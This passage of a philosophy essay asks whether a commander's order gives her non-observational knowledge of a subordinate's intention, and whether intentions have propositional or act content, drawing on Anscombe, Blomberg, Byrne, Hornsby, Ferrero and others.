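He doubts both inferences. "They know" may be true of the participants as a group without being true of each one, just as "they are surrounding the mayor" is. And even if each participant knows that they are surrounding the mayor, she may not know what any particular person is doing. She could perhaps work out that a man in the crowd is contributing somehow, but only if she knew he was one of the participants, and it is not obvious that she could know this without looking.

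Ben Laurence's account of collective action might seem to support the first inference. He compares a gang robbing a bank with strangers who happen to rush in at the same moment, each hoping to get some money for himself. The two groups may make exactly the same movements, but the gang's driver is waiting and its safecracker is listening to the safe because they are all robbing the bank. Since people usually know without observation what they are acting for, each member of the gang might know without observation that they are robbing it. Longworth replies that something several people do explains each person's act here. The driver is waiting so that *they* can rob the bank, and it is not clear that this is the ordinary relation between an agent and her purpose that gives her knowledge without observation. Laurence himself allows that a group can do something intentionally when only some of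 its members know what it is. Longworth considers this strategy less promising than the one based on testimony.

Blomberg (2018), in *Practical Knowledge and Acting Together*, reaches a more negative conclusion. A cook chopping onions can know without observation that he is making dinner, even if a power cut later stops him. But he can't know without observation that he is making dinner *with you*, because that depends on whether you decide to join in, which he has to find out. Blomberg contrasts the cook with a taxi passenger, who can know without observation that he is going to Golden Gate Park. The passenger depends on the driver, but only as part of the surroundings he takes for granted, much as the cook depends on his knife and chopping board.

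Practised partners are a harder case. Two people who have danced together for years may each know without observation what movement they are making together, including the other's part in it. Blomberg grants this, but says neither would know without observation that the other was making the movement intentionally. He thinks that would require them to be a single agent, or so alike in their preferences and reasoning that they were effectively clones. A captain with a well-drilled crew might likewise be sure of the manoeuvre without knowing what each sailor intends.

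Blomberg also considers David Velleman's proposal that people can create a single intention by speaking. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", the other replies "Then I will", and Velleman holds that the two statements together make up an intention they share. He models this on a man too lazy to leave his couch, who gets himself moving by announcing that he is going for a walk. Blomberg points out that this man doesn't need to hear himself, and could make the announcement while listening to loud music on headphones. But each of the two walkers has to hear the other and believe that the other is sincere. Blomberg concludes that they know by observation what they have jointly decided.

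Satne (2020), in *Practical knowledge and shared agency*, argues that people acting together can know what they are doing in the practical way Anscombe describes. In a game of catch, one player might say "we are playing catch, I am throwing, you are catching". Satne holds that perception and memory make this knowledge possible but are not its grounds, just as a painter needs to see the wall to know that she is painting it, but her sight of it is not the grounds of that knowledge. Blomberg rejects a similar defence of Velleman because group members still have to learn what a decision was, even if they may follow it automatically once they know about it.

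This is the same disagreement as the one about testimony. If hearing someone speak only makes knowledge possible, a captain can take a sailor's word and so know without observation what he intends, whether or not they are acting together. If hearing is part of her warrant, a joint decision made by speaking also depends on observation. So appealing to joint activity seems to add nothing to taking the sailor's word.

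### One activity or two

It is doubtful that a captain who stays in the lower cabin is acting together with the sailors who clean the upper one. Frederick Stoutland and Laurence both use hierarchies to show that a group can have practical knowledge. Stoutland suggests that Anscombe's building director and his workers could be a group that knows what it is building. Laurence describes a captain who orders a manoeuvre, which her first mate turns into separate orders for the crew. Blomberg replies that in these cases one person makes the decision and has the relevant knowledge. He would call the manoeuvre the captain's own action, which she can perform on such a scale because people obey her. On this view, the captain is related to her crew roughly as the passenger is to the taxi driver.

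On this description, the original example involves at least two activities. The captain is getting the floor cleaned, and the sailors are cleaning it. Like the passenger, she may know what she is doing without observation, but this is knowledge of her own project. Even if a sailor can adopt her intention, as Roth and Story think, describing the work as the captain's action does not show whether he has done so.

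In *Plural practical knowledge*, Roessler (2020) argues that Laurence's captain faces a dilemma. If she regards her crew as a mechanism, she can know that *she* is turning the ship, but this gives her no practical knowledge of what *they* are intentionally doing. If she regards them as people who act for reasons, she will realise that her own practical reasoning can take her only as far as giving orders. If asked how she knows the crew are turning the ship, she would say that she ordered them to and that they are trained and paid to obey. Roessler thinks this answer shows that her knowledge is not practical.

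The second half of this dilemma is less convincing than the first. A captain can regard her sailors as people and still rely on them without reasoning from their training and pay, even if she would mention both when asked. Piñeros Glasscock could treat these facts as background to the captain's knowledge. But if the captain thinks of her crew only as a means of moving the ship, knowing that the ship is turning does not give her knowledge of what they intend.

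The captain could also come upstairs with a mop and suggest that she and Ames clean the floor together. They would then share an activity, which seems to fit Roessler's proposal that the basic form of knowledge in shared activity is "I am doing x with you", and that it involves communication. But the captain would need Ames's agreement more than before, since she can't be cleaning the floor with him unless he joins in. When she only gives an order, she can know about her own project without hearing from Ames, but that knowledge doesn't include his mind.

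### What the order adds to an acceptance

The order still matters after Ames has accepted it, partly because it settles what his "Aye" means. A passenger who heard only the reply would know that he had agreed to something but not what, although the passenger would not need the order if Ames had said "I'm going to clean the cabin floor". The order also explains why Ames intends to clean the floor, and it lets the captain hold him to it. If he has to answer for disobeying, he may be less likely to change his mind before supper than if he had offered on a whim. This gives the captain a reason to expect Ames to keep that intention, but a passenger who knows about the order has the same reason.

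None of this gives the captain a better way than the passenger has to know what Ames intends now. Both can take his word, but the captain has more reason to worry that he may have said "Aye" only because she was the one asking. Cole has not said anything, so if an order can show a commander what someone intends without that person telling her, it has to do so in his case.

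## Whether the commander's own desire can be the ground

Cole has said nothing, and the captain can't see him. Apart from what she remembers about her crew, she has only her order and her own mind to go on. On one proposal, these are enough. Moran thinks a person can often find out what she intends by asking herself what to do, so perhaps the captain can find out what Cole intends by asking herself what she wants him to do. This would give her an advantage over the passenger, who would first have to find out what the captain wants.

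### Wanting, intending, ordering and believing

A captain who orders a sailor to clean a cabin normally wants him to clean it, intends that he clean it, and believes that the sailor intends to. But a commander can want something without ordering it. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, follows Raz in separating requests from expressions of desire. Someone who has asked a friend for too many favours lately may make it clear that she would love his help without asking for it. Owens also describes a boss who, to avoid souring relations with an employee, explains that an unpleasant job needs doing and that he is the best person for it, then leaves him to conclude that he ought to do it. She wants him to do it but has not ordered him to.

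Intending that someone act also differs from wanting him to. According to the website Hist-Analytic, Robert Audi distinguishes intending from hoping by how likely a person thinks the outcome is. Philosophers dispute whether one can intend another person's act at all. If one can, and Audi's distinction applies, a captain who expects her crew to ignore an order can only hope that they will carry it out. She would have to think it likely before she could intend it, so her intention could not be the original source of that belief.

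Finally, a captain can give an order without being sure that anyone intends to carry it out. *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) discusses people who say "I will probably go to the store". It argues against holding both that people who intend to do something must believe they will do it and that their intention commits them to doing it. If people can doubt that they will do what they intend, a captain can certainly doubt that a sailor intends to follow her order.

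### A rule like Byrne's

We can write Byrne's inference from "p" to "I believe that p" as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The corresponding rule for a commander would be:

*If I want S to do A and have ordered S to do A, believe that S intends to do A.*

Byrne's rule works even when its starting point is false. He borrows an example from André Gallois, in which a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger only because a fortune-teller said so. The belief is false and the man has no good reason for it, but he is still right that he has it. The commander's rule is less reliable when its starting point is false. If the captain thinks she has given an order but forgot to switch on the microphone, she will probably be wrong about the sailor too. Even if she is right about what she wants and what she ordered, she can be wrong about him, because he may have refused. The rule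 gives her a true belief only if he intends to do what she ordered, which he normally will if he has heard, understood and accepted the order.

Byrne also argues that his rule typically produces safe beliefs, meaning beliefs that could not easily have been false, though he grants that safety is not enough for knowledge. The captain's belief about a sailor is safe only if the sailor could not easily have refused. Her rule is more like another inference Byrne discusses, from dark grey skies to the conclusion that it will rain soon. That inference is often reasonable, but someone who has heard a trusted forecaster predict a dry, overcast day may not draw it. Similarly, the captain will stop believing that Cole intends to clean the cabin if she learns that the line was dead. An order is evidence of what an obedient sailor intends, just as grey skies are evidence of rain, so a captain who follows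 the rule appears to be reasoning from evidence, which the strictest sense of "without observing" rules out.

The rule does have one advantage over inferring people's intentions from what they will do. Byrne mentions Jonathan Bennett's example of a bomber pilot who intends to destroy a factory and expects the raid to kill ten thousand civilians as a side effect. An officer who ordered the raid might expect both results, but she would be wrong to conclude that the pilot intended both. The commander's rule leads her to believe only that he intends to destroy the factory, because that is all she ordered. Since this advantage comes from the condition about what she ordered, the rule would not lead her to think that the pilot intended to kill the civilians even if she secretly wanted them dead.

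### Desire as a guide to one's own intentions

The proposal starts from the idea that people learn what they intend by asking what to do, but then has the captain ask what she wants, which is a different question. Byrne suggests that a person can tell whether he wants to go to a concert by considering whether going would be desirable. But he rejects a similar inference from "going is the best option" to "I intend to go". A listless person may know that he has every reason to go to a dinner party and still not intend to go. Someone mixing a drink may intend to add the vodka before the orange juice although he thinks the order makes no difference. Byrne adds that people sometimes intend to do things they have no desire to do.

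So a person who consulted only her desires would sometimes be wrong about her own intentions, and there is little reason to expect the captain's desires to be a better guide to Cole's. Deciding what Cole is to do would be a closer parallel to deciding what to do oneself. The captain already decided that by giving the order, but she could not tell from her decision whether he accepted it.

Another of Byrne's arguments makes the proposal look doubtful. He points out that we don't seem to find people who know their own beliefs in the ordinary way but can learn about their own desires only as an outsider would, and he takes this as a sign that people know all their states of mind in broadly the same way. By contrast, a captain in her first week on a ship may know exactly what she wants and have no idea what her crew intend. If she later learns what they intend, she must have gained something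 besides knowledge of her own desires, such as experience of the crew or their acceptance of her authority.

### Orders without the desire

Suppose a colonel orders a lieutenant to have her platoon fill in a trench it has just dug. The lieutenant thinks this is pointless and would be glad of any excuse to drop it, but she passes the order on by radio. She seems to know what her soldiers intend just as well as if the order had been her own idea. But the rule does not apply, because she does not want them to fill in the trench.

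A defender could say that she does want this in a weak sense, because she wants to do her duty and her duty requires it. That is reasonable, but it does not help with a sergeant who phones a recruit and orders him to scrub the latrines, hoping he will refuse so that he can be punished. The recruit has never refused an order, and the sergeant hangs up already disappointed. His disappointment makes sense only because he believes the recruit intends to obey. He can't have based this belief on wanting the recruit to obey, since he wants him to refuse.

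Like Hart's drill sergeant, this one has still given a real order by Owens's definition. He presumably even wants the recruit to be obligated to obey, since otherwise there would be no disobedience to punish. But wanting the recruit to have that obligation is different from wanting him to obey.

Anscombe's remark that an order "is not as such the expression of a volition", which Hubbs quotes, fits both cases. Thomas Aquinas may seem to disagree with her. In CCEL's *Whether command is an act of the reason or of the will?*, an online text of an article from his *Summa Theologiae*, he concludes that command is an act of reason that presupposes an act of will. His argument is roughly this:

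1. To command someone is to declare to him what he is to do, and declaring is an act of reason.
2. Someone can declare this in the indicative, as in "This is what you should do", or in a way that moves the hearer to act, as in "Do this".
3. The will is the first of the soul's powers to move anyone to act, and reason moves people only by the will's power.
4. So when reason moves someone by commanding, it relies on an act of the will.

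This argument requires the commander to will something, but it doesn't show that she must want the act she commands for its own sake. The lieutenant wills to pass on the colonel's order, and the sergeant wills to set a trap. Anscombe can accept this, because an order can depend on an act of will without expressing it, just as a letter can depend on someone's having paid the postage without mentioning it.

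Aquinas also considers the objection that command must belong to the will because action follows a command at once, but does not follow at once from a judgment that something should be done. He answers that this shows only that command is an act of reason combined with "a kind of motion". Immediate action is easier to understand when a person's reason directs her own powers than when a captain directs a sailor. However strongly the captain wills an action, it still depends on Cole going along with her order.

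The condition about desire need not make the rule more reliable. Suppose the captain gave 50 of her 200 orders only because the ship's owners insisted, and that one of the four refusals was among those 50. If she follows the rule, she forms beliefs about the other 150 orders and is right about 147 sailors' intentions, or 98%. If she drops the condition, she forms 200 beliefs and is right about 196, which is also 98%. The condition prevents one false belief, but also 49 true ones.

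If instead all 4 refusals were of orders she disliked, she would be right every time about the orders she wanted carried out, but only 46 times out of 50 (92%) about the rest. This would probably be because the sailors could hear in her voice which orders she cared about. Her desire would then be useful evidence, but a passenger who noticed her tone could use it too.

### Wishes and unheard orders

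Wanting someone to do something is also not enough to know that he intends to do it. If the captain wants Cole to mend a net but never mentions it, she has no reason to think that he intends to. If a steward who has served her for years brings coffee whenever he sees that she wants some, she may well know that he is about to bring it, but only because she knows how observant he is. If she hid her tiredness well, she would want the coffee just as much, but he would not intend to bring it.

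Giving an order doesn't always fill this gap. If a gale drowns out the captain's order to clean the cabin, she has satisfied both conditions of the rule, but Cole forms no intention as a result. He might still have decided that morning to clean the cabin because he was bored. The captain's belief that he intends to clean it would then be true only by luck, since neither her desire nor her order influenced his intention.

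We could repair the rule by adding that Cole has accepted the order. If Hubbs is right that accepting an order requires forming an intention to carry it out, the captain would then be right whenever she applied the rule correctly, at least until Cole changed his mind. But the condition about desire would be unnecessary, because Cole would have the intention whether or not she wanted him to obey. And to know that Cole had accepted the order, she would already need to know that he intended to carry it out.

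### Wishful thinking

Believing something about a sailor because one wants it to be true may seem to be just wishful thinking. The same worry arises even about a person's own future, and discussions of it often start from Paul Grice's "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971). Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, cite Grice for the view that intending to do something entails believing that one will succeed. *Uncertainty and Intention* describes his view as being about acceptance instead of belief. On either version, someone who decides to go to a party thereby takes it that she will go, though she may have had no evidence of this before she decided. Byrne points out that an observer who knew her intention, and how often she fails to do what she intends, might think it rash to conclude that she will go. If she is sure of it anyway, she can seem to believe it because she wants to go.

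In *Authoritative Knowledge*, Piñeros Glasscock considers the same charge of wishful thinking against his captain, that she believes she will have a clean cabin because she wants one. He replies that the ground of her belief is her exercise of authority, which is different from her reasons for exercising it. She has already exercised her authority, whereas her reasons concern what she hopes to bring about. This answers the charge well, but it gives up the idea that her desire is the ground of her belief. So his account, the most developed defence of knowledge through giving orders, does not support the desire proposal.

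A captain could test herself by asking whether she would be less confident about Cole if she cared less about the cabin. If she would be, even though he would be just as likely to obey, she is thinking wishfully. If her confidence would stay the same, she is not relying on her desire. A defender might reply that she would never have given the order if she had not wanted the cabin clean. Even if true, this makes her desire a cause of her order, not a ground for believing that Cole has accepted it.

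### Practical reasons for belief

Marušić and Schwenkler defend a person's beliefs about her own future acts differently. They hold that intentions are beliefs based on practical reasons, meaning reasons that make an act seem worth doing. In Anscombe's example, someone says "I am going to fail this exam". She may believe this because she hasn't studied, or because she sees failing as worthwhile, perhaps to impress someone she is in love with. In the second case, whether she fails is up to her, so she doesn't need to wait for evidence of what she will do. Marušić and Schwenkler borrow David Velleman's distinction between accepting something "so as to reflect the truth" and accepting it "so as to create the truth".

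On their view, a person taking an exam may believe that she will fail only if she sees failing as worthwhile. The benefits of holding the belief are irrelevant. This makes their view more demanding than James's advice to the climber, which recommends a belief because it is useful.

Peacocke argues against treating intentions as beliefs. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. She concludes that there are no equivalent absurdities about intention, which suggests to her that intentions are not beliefs. Even if she is right, a belief that accompanies an intention might still rest on practical reasons.

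The argument could be extended to commanders as follows:

1. A person may believe that something will happen because she sees it as worth bringing about, as long as it is up to her whether it happens.
2. When a captain has effective authority over a sailor, it is up to her whether he cleans the cabin.
3. So she may believe that he will clean it because she sees this as worth bringing about.

The second premise is the weak point. Marušić and Schwenkler explain that when an act is up to a person, the answer to "Will I do it?" is whatever answer that person gives. The answer to "Will Cole clean the cabin?" depends in the same way on Cole, even if he nearly always gives the captain's answer. The captain's reasons also affect Cole differently than they affect her. If she decides to clean the cabin herself because an inspector is coming, the inspection gives her a reason to believe she will clean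 it and also moves her to do so. Cole may not know or care about the inspection, and then her reasons can't move him unless he lets her decide for him.

Marušić and Schwenkler say that someone who learns that an act will be difficult need not stop believing that she will do it, because she can strengthen her resolve or avoid temptation. A captain who learns that Cole is tired and resentful can likewise talk to him, offer him an hour's rest first, or send Ames instead, so it is reasonable for her to go on believing that the cabin will be clean by the evening. But if Cole is still making up his mind, he does not yet intend to clean it, and her plans for persuading him are no reason to believe that he does. Practical reasons may therefore support some of her beliefs about what she will get done, but they give very little support to a belief about what Cole intends now.

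### What the intention would be

A weaker proposal is that the captain learns from her desire only what Cole's intention would be, while her authority and his uptake give her reason to think that he has it. This division is sensible because, as Peacocke points out, knowing what one has in mind is different from knowing which attitude one takes towards it. A parent who suddenly thinks "my son will never be good at math" may wonder whether she believes this or was only entertaining the possibility. Someone who has put his car keys in an odd place may later remember that he formed a belief about where they were, but not what the belief was. Fred Dretske even held that people have special authority about what they think, but not about the fact that they think it.

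Peacocke rejects Dretske's view of self-knowledge because she thinks people can intentionally control which attitude they take up in conscious thought, and so know which one it is. But something like Dretske's view seems right about the captain. The captain knows what she has told Cole to do, so she knows what he would intend if he obeyed. But she does not control whether he takes her words as settling the question, as a suggestion, or as a joke, so she needs some other reason to believe that he has formed an intention at all.

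Even this weaker proposal overstates the role of desire. Suppose the captain wants Cole to clean the port cabin but says "starboard" by mistake, and he sets off to clean the starboard one. If she infers his intention from what she wanted, she will be wrong, even though a passenger who heard the order would get it right. If she just says "Do the cabin", knowing what she wants will help her remember which cabin she meant, but Cole's intention will depend on which one he thought she meant. The captain needs to know what she ordered and how Cole is likely to have understood it.

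The captain may not even know what she wants. In *Elusive reasons*, Lawlor argues that what people say about their own attitudes has authority partly because it reliably expresses the attitudes that govern their later choices. Suppose the captain sincerely thinks she wants Cole's cabin clean. He cleans it perfectly in ten minutes, but she is irritated and orders him to clean it again, because she had actually wanted to keep him busy. By Lawlor's standard, she was a poor authority on her own desire, but she was still right that Cole intended to clean the cabin. If her knowledge of his intention had rested on her desire, her mistake about the desire should have undermined that knowledge. But the mistake seems to make no difference, because she knew what she had ordered, and Cole had accepted the order.

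## What an intention is directed at: a proposition or an act

The captain can know what Cole will intend if he obeys, because she knows what she ordered him to do. But philosophers disagree about whether what he intends is a proposition or an act. Story holds that a commander and an obedient subordinate have separate intentions with the same content, which is possible only on some views of content.

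Suppose the captain orders a sailor, Ann, to clean the floor, and she accepts. On the propositional view, Ann intends that Ann clean the floor. The content of her intention is then a proposition, like the content of a belief, and can be true or false. On the act view, she intends to clean the floor. "To clean the floor" names an act, which is neither true nor false.

Hornsby (2016), in *Intending, knowing how, infinitives*, defends the view that intentions are directed at acts. She uses "act" to mean something that anyone might do, which is why an infinitive such as "to clean" can name one without a subject or a tense. Acts in this sense are not events, since someone can intend now to give £100 to Oxfam when she gets to work, although no event of giving has happened yet.

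Suppose the captain gives the same order to another sailor, Ben. We can write Clean(Ann) for the proposition that Ann cleans the floor, and Clean for the act of cleaning it. On the propositional view, Ann intends Clean(Ann) and Ben intends Clean(Ben). These are different propositions, since Ann might clean while Ben sleeps. On the act view, both intend Clean, which is also what the captain ordered each of them to do.

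### Reasons for the propositional view

Many philosophers explain what people do by saying how their beliefs, desires and intentions cause one another. This is easier if all these states have the same kind of content, and Hornsby thinks the wish for uniformity is one source of the propositional view. Another source is an argument about practical reasoning that she finds in John Broome's work. Applied to Ann, it goes as follows:

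1. Ann can express her intention by saying "I will clean the floor".
2. What she says expresses the proposition that Ann will clean the floor.
3. "To clean the floor", in "Ann intends to clean the floor", is another way of expressing that proposition.
4. So the content of her intention is that Ann will clean the floor.

Hornsby points out that the third step is an assumption, and someone who holds the act view will reject it. David Velleman also reaches the propositional view by thinking about practical reasoning. But Broome thinks intending a proposition involves being set to make it true, while Velleman thinks it involves representing the proposition as true, with the aim of doing so only if it is true.

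Consistency gives the propositional view better support. *Impersonal Intentions* (Morgan 2018) discusses Matthew Babb's example of Jill, who decides on Monday to phone her mother at four o'clock on Thursday. On Wednesday she forgets this and agrees to meet her boss at that time. When she notices the clash, she has to give up at least one of these intentions. If their contents are propositions, we can explain the conflict by saying that both can't be true. The same explanation works if Ann intends to clean the floor at four but believes that she will be ashore all afternoon.

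A defender of the act view can say that Jill's intentions conflict because nobody can do both acts at once. The conflict between Ann's intention and her belief is harder to explain, because an act can't contradict a belief. But Ann will carry out her intention only if she cleans the floor, and the proposition that she cleans it conflicts with her belief. This proposition need not be the content of her intention. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, argues that an attitude's content can differ from the conditions under which it succeeds. He accepts propositional contents himself, but people who reject them can also use the distinction.

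On the act view, it still matters who intends what. If Ann intends to stay aboard and Ben intends not to, they intend opposite acts, but neither is irrational. The propositional view seems to handle this better, because Stay(Ann) is consistent with the denial of Stay(Ben). But if Ann believes that it will rain and Ben believes that it won't, their beliefs contradict each other, and again neither is irrational. As Morgan notes, conflicting states of mind make for irrationality when one person has both, in a way that they don't when two people have one each. Reference to the person is therefore needed on both views, and consistency favours the propositional view only slightly.

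### Reasons for the act view

In *Propositionalism about intention*, Lucy Campbell (2018) argues that philosophers mostly take the propositional view for granted and have not met the burden of proving it. She thinks the act view should be the default because people usually say that someone intends to do something, though she accepts that this doesn't prove the act view. Her argument doesn't refute the propositional view either, but it means that we should not adopt that view just because it makes intentions resemble beliefs.

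People sometimes use "that" after "intend", as in "She intends that Johnnie go to the local school". Hornsby points out that "go" is a subjunctive, and that "Johnnie go to the local school" is neither true nor false. She also hears a difference between intending to pay a bill and intending that one pay it. Someone might say "I intend that I pay" because she means to wait until the restaurant has put something right. Annette Baier drew a related distinction between intending to do something and intending to get oneself to do it. If Ann hates cleaning, she might intend to get herself to clean by promising herself a drink afterwards. The proposition that Ann cleans seems to fit this plan as well as it fits a simple intention to clean, so a defender of the propositional view needs another way to tell them apart.

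Hornsby's best example is Aelfric, a powerful man who wants the Chair of the Board of Management to speak to the Regent. He has forgotten who the Chair is, so he looks at a labelled photograph and decrees that the man in it shall speak to the Regent. He doesn't realise that he is the man in the photograph. He now intends that a certain man, who is in fact himself, speak to the Regent, but he doesn't intend to speak to the Regent. So intending that someone do something is not enough for intending to do it, even when that person is oneself.

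Hornsby also connects intending with knowing how. People can't digest their food intentionally, apparently because digesting isn't something they know how to do. In general, people intend only what they know how to do or think they could come to know how to do. If knowing how relates a person to an act, intending plausibly does too. But Jason Stanley and others hold that knowing how is knowing a truth. They can accept Hornsby's connection and say that both states are propositional, so the connection doesn't decide between the two views.

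Intentions have to work together with motor representations, the states that control bodily movement. How they do so can seem puzzling if intentions are propositional and motor representations have a quite different format. *The do-able solution to the interface problem* argues that the best reason for rejecting propositional content also removes this puzzle. If so, that is another reason to accept the act view of Ann's intention, which has to get her own arms moving. It is less clear that the argument applies to the captain's intention that Ann clean the floor, since the captain only has to speak.

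### "That I clean"

A propositionalist can respond to Aelfric's case by making the content first-personal. Ann would then intend *that I clean*, written Clean(I). Aelfric intends that *that man* speak to the Regent, but he doesn't intend that *I* speak to the Regent. The content can still be true or false, since Clean(I) is true in Ann's case if she cleans.

John Perry's supermarket example shows why first-person thoughts are special. He followed a trail of sugar around the store, looking for the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was making the mess himself. He could have believed any number of things about that shopper without realising that he was the shopper, and without doing anything about his own sack.

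If contents are first-personal, Ann and Ben both intend Clean(I), but Ann's intention concerns Ann and Ben's concerns Ben, so it is hard to say whether they intend the same proposition. Hornsby illustrates this difficulty with the example of Hannah, who intends to go home. If the "I" in Hannah's intention has a sense that only Hannah can use, nobody else can grasp the proposition she is supposed to intend. But other people understand what Hannah intends, and anyone else who intends to go home shares her intention.

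David Lewis offered a way round this in 1979 by taking the contents of attitudes to be properties that people ascribe to themselves. Everyone who thinks that he himself is making the mess ascribes the same property to himself, and Ann's and Ben's intentions could also involve the same property. Hornsby likes this treatment of Perry's belief but does not think it explains intentions. Perry discovered that he was making a mess, whereas people come to intend things by making up their minds. Even if Aelfric finds out that he is the Chair, he may not intend to speak to the Regent, because he may see no reason to.

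The captain can't share Ann's first-personal content. If the captain intended Clean(I), she would intend to clean the floor herself, so Ann has to turn the captain's "you" into her own "I". Suppose the captain pins up a note that reads "The junior hand is to clean the floor". Ann, who manages the duty roster, reads it and goes to look for the junior hand. She doesn't know that she is now the junior hand, because a newer recruit left the ship that morning. She understands the note, accepts the captain's authority and intends that the junior hand clean the floor. But she doesn't intend to clean it, and the captain would be wrong to believe that she did.

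Morgan describes Ruth Millikan's alternative way to treat such cases. Millikan thinks each of us has an "active" name for ourselves, which leads directly to action but otherwise works much like a proper name. Morgan writes Millikan's own as "@RM", so Ann's would be "@Ann". On this view Ann and Ben no longer have the same content, because @Ann and @Ben are different names. The captain can think about Ann cleaning the floor, but not in the way that leads Ann to act.

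### Castañeda's practitions

Hector-Neri Castañeda thought the contents of intentions were practitions, which are neither propositions nor acts, and held that commands have practitions as their contents too. Kapitan (1984) distinguishes propositions from practitions by how they join a subject to a predicate, as "X does A" and "X to do A" respectively. "I am running" expresses a proposition, while "I shall run" expresses a practition. In the "X to do A" form, the captain's order to Ann has the content *Ann to clean*, and Ann's intention has the content *I to clean*. Practitions have subjects, as propositions do, but like acts they are neither true nor false.

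Practitions are useful because people reason with orders and intentions. For example, if Ann is to clean either the floor or the galley, and is not to clean the galley, it follows that she is to clean the floor. Kapitan reports that practitions can be premises and conclusions in valid inferences, under the same principles as propositions. Practitions can't be true, but in *Imperative Designated Values*, a chapter of his *Thinking and Doing*, Castañeda argues that commands have a value analogous to truth, which he calls Legitimacy. Implication preserves Legitimacy as it preserves truth, so if the two premises about Ann are legitimate, the conclusion is too.

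This weakens the argument from reasoning for the propositional view, because it suggests that contents can be suitable for reasoning without being true or false. But it also requires an extra kind of content and a theory of what makes a command legitimate.

The following table applies the four views to Ann and Ben, on the assumption that both accept the order.

| View | The order to Ann | Ann's intention | Ben's intention |
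|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Clean(Ann) | Clean(Ann) | Clean(Ben) |
| First-personal | Clean(you) | Clean(I) | Clean(I) |
| Castañeda's | Ann to clean | I to clean | I to clean |
| Act | Clean | Clean | Clean |

In every row of the table, Ann must obey the order by cleaning the floor in order to carry it out. Hubbs quotes Anscombe's term for this requirement, "execution-condition". The views differ on what Ann has in mind when she sets out to carry out the order.

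### Whether one person can intend another's act

On the ordinary propositional view, the captain and Ann can intend the same proposition, Clean(Ann). But many philosophers accept the own-action condition, according to which people can intend only their own actions. Baier, for example, wrote that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions". If Baier is right, the captain can't strictly intend that Ann clean the floor. The captain can intend only her own actions, such as getting Ann to clean it.

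Babb defends a similar view with the sentence "Jill intends Jack to go running". He thinks this must mean that Jill intends to see to it that Jack goes running. Otherwise, it would imply that Jill has direct authority over Jack's agency and literally makes his decisions, which she could do only if she were Jack. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a captain can decide for a sailor in the way the sailor decides for himself.

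Morgan agrees that nobody can make another person's decisions in this sense, but he denies that this supports Babb's view of intention. We might also say that Jill intends that the tea be in the cup. The tea makes no decisions, so if this sentence also needs "see to it" to make sense, the reason can't be that Jill would otherwise be making someone else's decision. Campbell adds that if she means to bribe someone called Mynn to wash the dishes, we can truly say just that she intends Mynn to wash them. The intention will fail unless Campbell acts on it, but a report of what she intends need not mention that. Similarly, if someone believes that she needs ink cartridges because she is running out of ink, we can truly report just that she believes she needs cartridges.

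Ferrero rejects the own-action condition. He starts with a simpler attitude he calls aiming, in which an agent keeps a goal in view, adjusts to setbacks and takes advantage of favourable conditions. These conditions can include other people's actions, and sometimes the agent only has to watch events and stay ready to step in. All her efforts have to start with her, but Ferrero argues that this concerns where her aim comes from, not what it is directed at. He thinks intentions are more sophisticated aims that must also meet demands of stability and consistency, none of which limits them to the agent's own acts.

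On his account, the basic form of an intention is "S intends that *g*", where *g* is a goal. He distinguishes three ways an agent's own actions can be involved. Someone may intend to be at a party however he gets there, even if he is carried there asleep. He may plan to drive because that is the most sensible way to get there. Or driving may be part of his goal, because he wants to show off his new car. Other people's actions can also play the last two roles. If the captain intends that the floor be clean and expects Ann to clean it, the captain will be just as happy if a passenger does it. If the captain mainly wants to keep Ann busy, Ann's cleaning is part of the goal, which would not be met if a passenger did the work instead.

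Ferrero's view also allows another kind of match. If *g* is that the floor be clean, then Ann, Ben and the captain can all intend the same thing, even though it refers to none of them. But Ann could share this goal while planning to leave the work to Ben, which is not what the captain told her to do. Campbell objects that Ferrero assumes without argument that goals are states of affairs and therefore suitable contents for a propositional view.

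Even on Ferrero's account, the captain does not intend Ann's act in the way Ann does. Ferrero would say that when Ann decides to clean after lunch, her deciding, waiting and scrubbing are all part of one continuous course of guidance. The captain, however, intends that Ann form her own intention to clean and carry it out successfully. This difference explains how Hart's drill sergeant can intend his recruit to fail. Ferrero thinks it is normally paradoxical to intend to start an act of one's own but not to succeed in it, while it is not paradoxical to intend this for someone else.

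### Intending that we do something

The same dispute arises when people act together. Michael Bratman holds that each participant in a shared activity has an intention of the form "I intend that we J", where J is the activity. Suppose the captain orders Ann and Ben to carry a heavy table upstairs. If they do this as a shared activity, then on Bratman's view each intends that the two of them carry the table upstairs. If intentions are propositional, Ann's and Ben's intentions this time have the same content, and the captain could have an intention with that content too.

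Intentions of this kind are puzzling if Roth is right that people can intend only what they think they can settle, since Ben's part in carrying the table is up to Ben. One suggestion is that each participant intends the activity on condition that the other does. Roth replies that such intentions settle nothing. If each person's intention depends on the other's, then each intention depends on itself, and neither person has yet decided to act. So if Ann tells the captain "I will if Ben will", and Ben says "I will if Ann will", the captain has not learned that either of them intends to carry the table. Her order may help them out of this circle by giving each a reason to expect the other to start.

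Philosophers also disagree about whether intending that a group do something requires intending to play a part in it. *I intend that we J (2020)*, a conference paper, presents cases in which a person seems to intend that "we" do something without intending to do anything she thinks of as contributing. It also questions Kirk Ludwig's argument that we should understand "intends that" in terms of "intends to". If Ludwig is right, the captain's intention that Ann clean is an intention to do something herself, so it only appeared to match Ann's intention.

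### Giving an intention one does not have

On the act view, the captain doesn't have the intention that her order gives Ann. Ann intends to clean the floor, but if the captain intended to clean it too, she would be preparing to do so herself. The captain may not even be able to form the intention she gives. A captain with two broken arms can order Ann to climb the rigging, although she can't intend to climb it herself. Her order gives Ann an act to intend, much as a composer who can't play the violin can give a violinist something to play.

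This requires a change in the view that an order passes the commander's intention to the subordinate. If the captain intends that Ann clean the floor, and Ann intends to clean it, their intentions don't have the same content, though Story supposes they do. The two intentions are still compatible, because Ann fulfils both if she cleans the floor as ordered. Story could keep most of his account by saying that Ann lets the captain settle which act she will intend. Hart's drill sergeant then looks less exceptional, because the captain also gives a subordinate an intention that he doesn't have himself.

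The act view also needs an account of the captain's own intention. Campbell rejects the version on which every intention has an act as its content, because that version treats every intention as an intention to do something oneself. On a mixed version, Ann's intention has an act as its content, while the captain's intention about Ann has a different kind of content. The captain may know her own intention as securely as anyone knows their own mind, but it is a different intention from Ann's. So an argument that authority gives a commander first-person knowledge of a subordinate's intention can't rely on the two intentions having the same content.

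### Knowing the content and knowing the intention

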